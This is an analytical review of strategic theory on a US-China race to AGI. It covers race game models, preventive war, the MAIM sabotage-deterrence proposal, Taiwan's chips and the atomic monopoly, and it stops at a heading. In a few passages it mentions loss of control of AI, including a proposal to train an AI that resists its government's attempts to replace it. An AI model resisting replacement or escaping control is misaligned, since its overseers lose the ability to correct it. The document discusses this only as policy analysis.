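If this is right, Kreps's argument that a more transparent race to AGI would be safer holds best while nobody knows which research will lead to AGI and a small lead matters little. Once the path is clear and a lead of a few weeks might decide the race, publishing exactly how close the two countries are could make both reckless.

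Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's work can cause a disaster, even if that side loses. Each side then bears only part of the responsibility for safety and takes less care. An AGI race would probably be like this, since people could lose control of the second-best system as well as the best.

### RAND's model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, and exactly one of them builds AGI.

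The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
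|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating too. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also causes the loss *c*. The game therefore depends on whether (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*.

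Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.1, so that accelerating is worth 40. If *c* is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 30 each, though they could have had 50 each at the baseline pace. If *c* is 60, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will if it expects the other to. Both staying at baseline and both accelerating are then equilibria, and the countries have to coordinate on the better one.

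In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They can agree that both will stay at baseline, and that both will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Take *c* as 20 again, and suppose the two countries earn the same amount from AI before AGI arrives at either pace. Keeping the agreement is worth 50. Breaking it is worth 30, plus 40 times the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. Cheating is worth more only if that chance is above 50%. So an agreement can hold even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can detect cheating quickly, which is a problem of verification. The agreement becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

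Abraham and colleagues list many changes that could alter the result. Some matter a great deal for the United States and China:

- The second country might do better than the first, by copying cheaply.
- Haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the hasty country down.
- The two governments might see the risks differently.
- AGI might never arrive.

A country is also harder to hold to an agreement if it would earn much more in the interim by accelerating. *The IAEA Solution* models a way to compensate such a country, through a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This kind of pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

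The model makes the doubtful assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is racing loses nothing by joining in. If two racers are more dangerous than one, that country might prefer to hold back.

### How beliefs about risk change the game

Here is an example without that assumption. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and an agreed share of the benefits is worth 50. A catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each side. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both countries are careful, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. A lone racer wins 90% of the time, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

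If both are careful, each gets 95% of 50 minus 5% of 100, which is 42.5. If only one races, it gets 80% of 90 minus 20% of 100, which is 52, and its careful rival gets 80% of 10 minus 20% of 100, which is −12. If both race, each gets 60% of 50 minus 40% of 100, which is −10.

This game is only narrowly a prisoner's dilemma, since a country whose rival races gets −10 by racing and −12 by being careful. The table shows how the game changes when only one assumption changes.

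| Change | Both careful | Lone racer | Careful against a racer | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 52 | −12 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Catastrophe costs 150 | 40 | 42 | −22 | −30 | Chicken |
| Catastrophe costs 200 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | −50 | Caution is always best |
| Lone racer's risk is 30% | 42.5 | 33 | −23 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Winning is worth 80, losing 20 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 | −10 | Caution is always best |

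In a game of chicken, each side wants to race if the other is careful and to be careful if the other races. Both have a reason to look committed to racing, so that the other will give way. If neither gives way, the result is a disaster.

In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With the numbers in the table, a country should be careful only if it is at least 58% sure that its rival will be.

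In the last row, a lead is less valuable but the dangers are the same, and racing no longer makes sense. The value of a lead therefore matters as much in these games as the likelihood of a catastrophe.

A small difference in estimated risk can change which game the two countries appear to be playing. An official who puts the risk from a lone racer at 24% sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 26% sees a stag hunt. Nobody can estimate the danger of a technology that doesn't exist yet to within two percentage points, so two sensible officials could agree about nearly everything and still give their governments opposite advice.

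The two governments may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose Washington puts the harm at 200, Beijing puts it at 100, and both know this. Beijing races and Washington stays careful, and Washington's expected payoff is −32 by its own estimate. That payoff would rise to 37.5 if Washington could convince Beijing that the danger was as great as Washington believed. But Beijing has good reason to distrust warnings from a rival that wants it to slow down. The same would be true if Beijing were the more worried government.

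Real disagreements would be messier than those in formal models. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

### Whether a lead can buy caution

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead large enough that it could give up some of it to improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support. In its model, when every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so the leader is more cautious when its lead is bigger.

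The enmity between the two countries matters as much as the length of the lead. If export controls made America's lead 50% longer but also made the two countries 50% more hostile, the leader would be no safer. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore consider whether the way of getting it would increase hostility.

The rival may also respond to a pause by racing harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it as safe as possible. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The countries end up in one of four "worlds", depending on the gap between them, the value of winning and how bad a catastrophe would be. In one world both pause, in another both race, and in a third the outcome depends on trust.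 In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Let the leader be ahead by a third more than the boost that racing provides, with only a little luck involved. (In the paper's terms, the gap is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.1.) The formulas then put the countries in Subversion:

| | Leader wins | Risk of catastrophe |
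|---|---|---|
| Both race | 88% | 15% |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 62% | 6% |

The pause makes everyone safer, but it gives the leading country a much larger risk of losing the race. Pausing is still that country's best choice, given how bad a catastrophe would be. A government that cared less about catastrophe would race instead.

If the lead were more than three times the boost from racing, the laggard's chance of overtaking a paused leader would be only about 3%. Aschenbrenner's best reply is therefore that the United States needs a big lead. But a big lead can also be dangerous, because a laggard with no hope of winning has little to lose by gambling. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard facing a moderate rival leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising the same research, report that a wider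 gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

If the two countries are level, neither has a lead to use. With the same winner-takes-all prize, the formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive imply that both will race unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that threshold, a joint pause is possible if the countries trust each other. Only when a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as winning is good does pausing become each country's best choice regardless of what its rival does.

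### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. It accepts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In that case, the paper argues, a rival might attack the project to protect itself. AI that improved fast enough to give such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control it, and whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

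They also offer a reply to Aschenbrenner. A rival that knows about the project will refrain from attacking only if it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This reply is good but not conclusive. A rival might hold off because it fears nuclear war, or because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence. Two separate questions are whether states would attack and whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, as the proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) assumes.

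Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, which they chose only as an illustration. For the stag hunt in the earlier table, it is 58%.

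Their own example shows how easily the conclusion could fail. They imagine that the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. They accept that a state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

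The choice to race also depends on how much a government values a world without superintelligence. Suppose, in the worked example, that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, so that both are worth 0, and that a joint decision not to build superintelligence carries no risk. A lone racer then gets 72. A government that mainly wants to survive might value the joint decision at 90 and hold back if it trusted its rival, while one that wants to dominate might value it at 50 and race. Katzke and Futerman assume governments of the first kind. American talk of winning the race sounds more like the second kind, though politicians often talk that way about contests they would be glad to settle.

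A much more pessimistic article from the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. It argues that ignoring the danger is rational because both countries share it, while only the winner gets the prize. That doesn't follow, because a catastrophe would be just as bad for Americans if China shared it. Racing could be rational if a government believed that losing was about as bad as being destroyed, but a government that thinks it could survive coming second has no reason to believe that.

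*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches the same stag hunt differently, by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and changing the payoffs one at a time. If both countries race, they do worse than people think, because things can go wrong in several separate ways. A country that races alone gains less, because a decisive advantage is hard to get. Two countries that hold back gain more, because they can work together on safety. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the argument depends on the reasons for each change.

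Some of those reasons are strong. Much safety research consists of tests for whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. Supporters of racing reply that better AI is more useful to safety researchers, both as something to study and as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this is partly true but point out that AI can't do much to speed up laws, treaties or changes in public opinion.

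The best objection to the case against racing is that it is irrelevant if China will race anyway, since the best response to a racer in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes China more likely to do so.

They mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but they don't pursue the idea, even though it makes a big difference to the case they leave open. In the worked example, once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 110, being careful is better even against a rival that is certain to race. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than foreign domination, and that a second racer adds a lot to the danger, has good reason to hold back whatever China does.

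These papers are not independent. Dung also co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues. Two of Dung's co-authors on the former work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. That is a reason to examine the models' payoffs closely, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

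### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI, which has not been the case in America so far. If China agreed to slow down, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* suggest that the number of competitors matters: among bitter rivals that know everything about one another, the risk of disaster is 75% with five and 52% with two. A government could therefore make the race safer by getting its own companies to cooperate, without any help from abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would achieve little if either government could not control its companies.

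Countries also don't have payoffs in the way people do. A president might get the credit for winning within one term and leave the risk to a successor. Roussel and colleagues note that elections encourage short-term decisions that may harm the country in the long run. And if Katzke and Futerman are right about how winning would affect power at home, it could greatly benefit a few people in the winning country while being terrible for everyone else there.

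In most of these models, each country decides only once, though real governments can change course. This probably makes the models too pessimistic about cooperation while AGI is still some way off, as the repeated version of RAND's model shows. A country can slow down a little, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Most of the models also leave out intermediate options, such as continuing to build AI while spending much more on safety.

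Finally, the models assume that the race ends, and payoffs are settled, as soon as one country builds AGI. In reality, AGI may not arrive at a single moment, and the losing country can keep building its own. A gradual finish would make a small lead less decisive, which favours caution, but it would also make an agreement harder to write.

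## Theories of sabotage, preventive attack and deterrence

A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may consider stopping it by force, even if both sides would prefer a deal. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains why. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. But when power is shifting, the rising side can't credibly promise to keep the bargain once it is stronger, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

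Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes before America reaches AGI and 90 comes after. A war today would give each country a 50% chance of winning everything, but each would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Both prefer an equal split, which is worth 50 to each.

Suppose AGI would raise America's chance of winning a later war to 90%. China could then expect to win only 9 of the remaining 90 by fighting, and would lose 10 in doing so, so it would have to accept whatever terms Washington offered. If it keeps the peace, China can therefore count on at most the 10 that comes before AGI, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

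Nobody in this example is irrational or misinformed. Washington might sincerely want the equal split, but Beijing has to worry about what an American government would do after AGI arrives.

The conclusion depends heavily on the cost of war. If war cost China more than 40, China would do better to wait and accept the consequences. A nuclear war would cost far more, and although Americans debated preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, the United States never started one. Fearon also doubts that AGI would shift power so far against a nuclear state. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he concludes that fear of a rival's AGI does not justify a preemptive attack. But leaders who believed that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence would face the commitment problem even if they were wrong.

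Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance to make its promise binding once it had a decisive advantage. One possibility is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. China would have to trust that the training had worked. Americans might also hesitate to build an AI that resists the US government's attempts to replace it, since that is close to what people mean by loss of control.

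Delaney also gives a more hopeful reason to believe such a promise. Even with a decisive advantage, America might lose more than it gained by subduing China. If so, the promise would be easy to believe because America would have no incentive to break it.

A threatened state might have other reasons not to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, steal what it could, and expect to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The attacker need not be the country that is behind. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals.

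### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is much cheaper than war, which makes it a more tempting answer to the commitment problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed to build a system of deterrence on that temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. It relies on four claims:

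1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI, and either would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals will understand this in time.
3. They can disrupt the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and most AI companies have weak security.
4. Defending against all this would take a lot of time and slow the project down.

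If these are true, a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage before it succeeded. Each state would know this and hold back.

Under the proposal, a state would start with espionage and escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this state of affairs may arise by default, and cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It adds that the situation would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

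Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states should go further by discussing which projects would provoke an attack, avoiding drastic defences against sabotage of their data centres, and moving towards inspections. The aim is to prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until a more reliable system can replace MAIM.

Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need to meet the conditions for MAD, because it doesn't depend on retaliation or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage.

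Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks one of the most useful features of mutual assured destruction (MAD), the ability to wait when a warning is uncertain. A president warned of a possible nuclear attack can wait because submarines will survive to retaliate. But if the uncertain warning is that a rival is near superintelligence, the president may think that waiting means losing the chance to act at all.

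### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a breakthrough in AI might be easy to miss, unlike nuclear missiles in flight. Developers could hide a project or spread it over many data centres, and spies who found it could still misjudge what its models can do.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that even AI developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, so an early inspection might miss the danger.

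Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat works only if the state making it can detect the conduct it would punish, which requires the inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects. Abecassis worries that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this takes months or years.

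Delaney explains that China will have no time to react if AI progress is too fast, and no need to react if it is so slow that America may never get a decisive advantage. MAIM works only at speeds in between, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

Good spying would not be enough, because someone also has to draw the right conclusion from the reports. Delaney thinks predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development. Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could have excellent intelligence on American AI and still not believe it was in danger.

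### Whether anyone can say when to attack

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But automation comes gradually, so a company can let AI do half of the work, then 80%, then 95%, without any step looking like a reason for war. Abecassis and other critics call this salami slicing. It may already be happening, since AI engineering now depends heavily on coding agents and no government is known to have attacked a data centre because of it.

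Abecassis also objects that this line comes very late. The same AI agents that write ordinary software could quickly turn to improving AI, so a rival would have little room for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Mueller notes that a precise line can even be a disadvantage, because an opponent then knows how far it can safely go.

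This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but the comparison with cyberattacks isn't very close. Countries don't ordinarily need to knock out a rival's power grid, so they lose nothing by staying well clear of the line. But AI research is one of America's most valuable industries, so its companies would go right up to any vague line and might cross it without knowing.

MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can observe factories and data centres more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. However, an earlier line would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and states would be threatening force over facilities that the United States and China are building as fast as they can.

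### Whether sabotage would achieve enough

Attacks might only slow a project down. Developers who discover sabotage can restore an earlier version of their model, and a company that loses one data centre can move the work to another. Abecassis estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either.

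A delay could still be useful. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind America, so a six-month delay to American work would let China draw level. But if each country delayed the other by six months, the gap would stay the same and both would be more hostile. Stealing a model would close the gap more quietly. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted theft as arguably a maiming attack.

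It is also unclear whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about all it would lose if the threat were carried out. If sabotage had an 80% chance of stopping a project, a state that ignored the threat would keep a 20% chance of getting superintelligence, while one that obeyed would have none. Cautious leaders might still decline to risk a huge investment on those odds. Bolder ones would give up only if the threat included further punishment, such as attacks on other industries, which would make the threat much more dangerous.

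Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on defences and might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Those steps would presumably be military, since they would come after lesser sabotage had failed. The argument explains how a state could justify escalating, but gives little reason to think that escalation would stop short of war.

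### Whether data centres could escape

Sabotage would become harder if companies spread their training across many sites or moved it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think modern data centres are too large and give off too much heat for this to be easy. Mazarr thinks America and China each already have too many AI-related targets, numbering in the hundreds, for the other to hit them all without nuclear weapons.

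Both could be right, because they refer to different sets of targets. Training one frontier model might take only a few very large sites, and an attacker trying to interrupt it could ignore the rest. An attacker trying to halt a country's AI development for years would face something like Mazarr's hundreds of targets. MAIM looks more practical for interrupting a single bid for superintelligence than for holding a country back.

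Moving underground would take years and could itself cause a crisis, because a rival that saw the work begin would know it was about to lose its ability to interfere. This is the commitment problem again on a smaller scale. The builder can promise not to misuse its protected data centres, but nobody can hold it to that promise once they are finished.

For this reason, supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay vulnerable. Delaney says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should favour remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also helps criminals and terrorists, and another part of the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed is to keep advanced AI away from terrorists. The American government would also have to persuade several private companies to leave their most valuable property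 exposed to a foreign power. Mueller observes that this would be difficult physically as well as politically, because the American industry is so large and has so much spare capacity.

### Whether threats against a nuclear power are credible

The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy held that America might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China could risk nuclear war even by sabotaging an American AI project remotely, and that a missile strike would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

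Smaller attacks are safer. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which an attack would not provoke a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure where it lies, and a victim may not know whom to blame for a subtle attack. But attacks small enough to hide will probably do less damage. The central difficulty with MAIM is that a nuclear power may have no form of sabotage that is both strong enough to stop its rival and safe enough to threaten or carry out.

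Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect governments to adopt this view as they understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes might well change, since a Chinese government that believed its survival was at stake would accept risks that seem crazy now. But it is much more doubtful that Washington would see a Chinese attack as self-defence.

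Threats intended to slow a project might also lead its developers to hurry and skip safety tests. Mazarr notes that whoever reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack. An article from the Lowy Institute warns that states would have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI to stop the other side from deploying one first.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that America would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they help separate the question of whether MAIM is likely to emerge from the question of whether it is desirable. Delaney says the second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be,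 how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

### Deterrence without sabotage

In 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against misuse of AI. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first, and would have the United States prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces too.

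Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer lasting dominance. If that is right, neither government will ever have a good reason to strike, and resilience is the better policy. If progress is sudden, the promises in his plan run into the commitment problem, and Mazarr admits that promises would not be enough by themselves. Rendall and colleagues think they can see early signs of an intelligence explosion. If those signs are real, they count against relying on slow progress.

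Some precautions make sense in either case. Mueller recommends that states get better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, because this discourages attacks without threatening anyone. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. American companies have exaggerated a good deal because it attracts investment, and Mueller acknowledges that the government has relatively little influence over this.

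### Stokes's proposals for intervention and theft

Most of this debate concerns possible Chinese sabotage of an American project. Jacob Stokes considers the reverse in his August 2026 study for CNAS. He recommends that American officials rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how they would act. If China develops AGI first, he wants Washington to be ready to copy the technology through reverse engineering or theft. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres.

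A rehearsal doesn't commit a government to attack, and it might teach officials how bad their options are. A government that has never considered the question could make worse choices in a crisis. But Chinese officials will hear about such exercises, and they can't easily tell whether the American government is studying an attack or planning one. That would be partly desirable under MAIM, since a threat has to be known to deter, but it would undermine the promise not to strike in Mazarr's plan.

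Stokes also recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. This has to come first, because without it an American president would have to guess at a nuclear power's progress in AI when deciding whether to bomb it.

Theft is much less dangerous than his other proposal. It would narrow a gap without destroying anything, and America has the chips to run what it stole. But if the stolen system were unsafe, two countries would have it instead of one. If China expected theft, it would guard its work more closely, and Washington would have less information in a crisis. Washington could also hardly expect Beijing not to steal American models while the United States was preparing to steal Chinese ones.

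Beijing's view of these theories is hard to judge from American writing. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual, and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, China is unlikely to attack soon, but it may also be ignoring signals it would have to notice for MAIM to work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles, and mutual deterrence requires both sides to know they are part of it.

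### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons other than stopping an AGI project. Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than the AI industry, and the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that American AI companies rely on, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat this dependence as a strategic weakness.

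The usual argument is that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from invasion. A war would probably stop production, which would also hurt the Chinese companies that buy Taiwanese chips, and China would struggle to run captured factories without foreign machines, materials and specialists. An invasion would therefore destroy much of what makes the island economically valuable.

This argument works less well if Beijing cares mainly about the gap with America rather than its own losses. Export controls already keep many of the best chips out of China, so China would lose less than America if nobody could get them. Tighter controls weaken this reason for restraint. A blockade could also slow American AI without an attack on American soil.

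How much cutting off Taiwan's chip supply would slow an AGI project depends on how close the project is to finishing. If an American company had a million chips and was adding another million a year when its supply stopped, it would have 14% fewer chips after two months than it otherwise would have had, and 50% fewer after a year. Cutting off Taiwan would therefore be a poor way to stop an AGI that was weeks away, but it could do serious damage to a project that needed several more years of growth. Any temptation to do it should be strongest well before AGI is close.

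Building chip factories in America would eventually reduce China's temptation to attack Taiwan in order to cut off America's chip supply. But a Chinese government that mainly wanted to hurt American AI would have a reason to act before the factories opened. One that mainly wanted Taiwan would have a reason to wait, since Americans might be less willing to fight for the island once they no longer needed its chips.

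AI projects could become targets in a war between the US and China, whatever its cause. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to pressure the other country or weaken its forces, and Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan began. Washington might read a limited attack on a data centre in peacetime as a warning about superintelligence, but during a war over Taiwan it would probably see the same attack as escalation.

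## Historical comparisons

The United States has had a monopoly on a technology before, has tried and failed to put that technology under international control, and has raced rivals who turned out to be well behind. None of these cases closely resembles AGI, but they show how governments behaved when they faced choices that the models and theories describe only in the abstract.

### What the atomic monopoly bought

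Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on atomic weapons from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That monopoly should have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage if a lead in one technology could.

The American nuclear monopoly made Stalin careful. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* finds that Soviet leaders dismissed the bomb in public but feared it in private. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, but he left the air routes open and didn't jam the radars that the American and British airlift depended on. He ended the blockade the next year without getting what he wanted. The study reports little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the risk of an American nuclear response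 during the Berlin crisis, so some of this caution may have had other causes.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not make Stalin obey the United States. The Soviet Union tightened its grip on eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, at first took a hard line, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he turned to cooperation in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

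One reason is that America had very few atomic bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, while military planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble each bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, no crew hit the target. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun most of western Europe within two to six months of the start of a war.

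These weaknesses help explain why America did not attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. Supporters of such an attack included LeMay and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The military historian Gentile notes that striking first clashed with a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about their views. The public was also tired of war, and the air force didn't know where the Soviet atomic facilities were.

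American overconfidence about how long the country's nuclear monopoly would last also helped keep the peace. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. This is a problem for proposals that the United States and China watch each other's AGI projects more closely, because good intelligence might convince a worried government that it has to act now.

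The Soviet Union caught up in the nuclear race through a crash programme that Stalin ordered in August 1945, while much of his country was in ruins. One historian estimates that it cost more than the American programme. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied designs. The US government also helped by publishing a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been much more accurate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

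The comparison between AGI and the American atomic monopoly is weakest on speed. Klaus Fuchs's secrets saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A stolen AGI model would need only chips to run on. The leading country could also deploy AGI much faster than the United States could deploy atomic bombs, because software can be copied in minutes and the bombs had to be assembled by hand. Unlike atomic bombs, AGI could also help design its successors. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that the first country to build AGI might therefore keep its monopoly almost indefinitely. That would require an intelligence explosion and very good security, but the fact that the American atomic monopoly ended after four years doesn't rule it out.

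### Why the Baruch Plan failed

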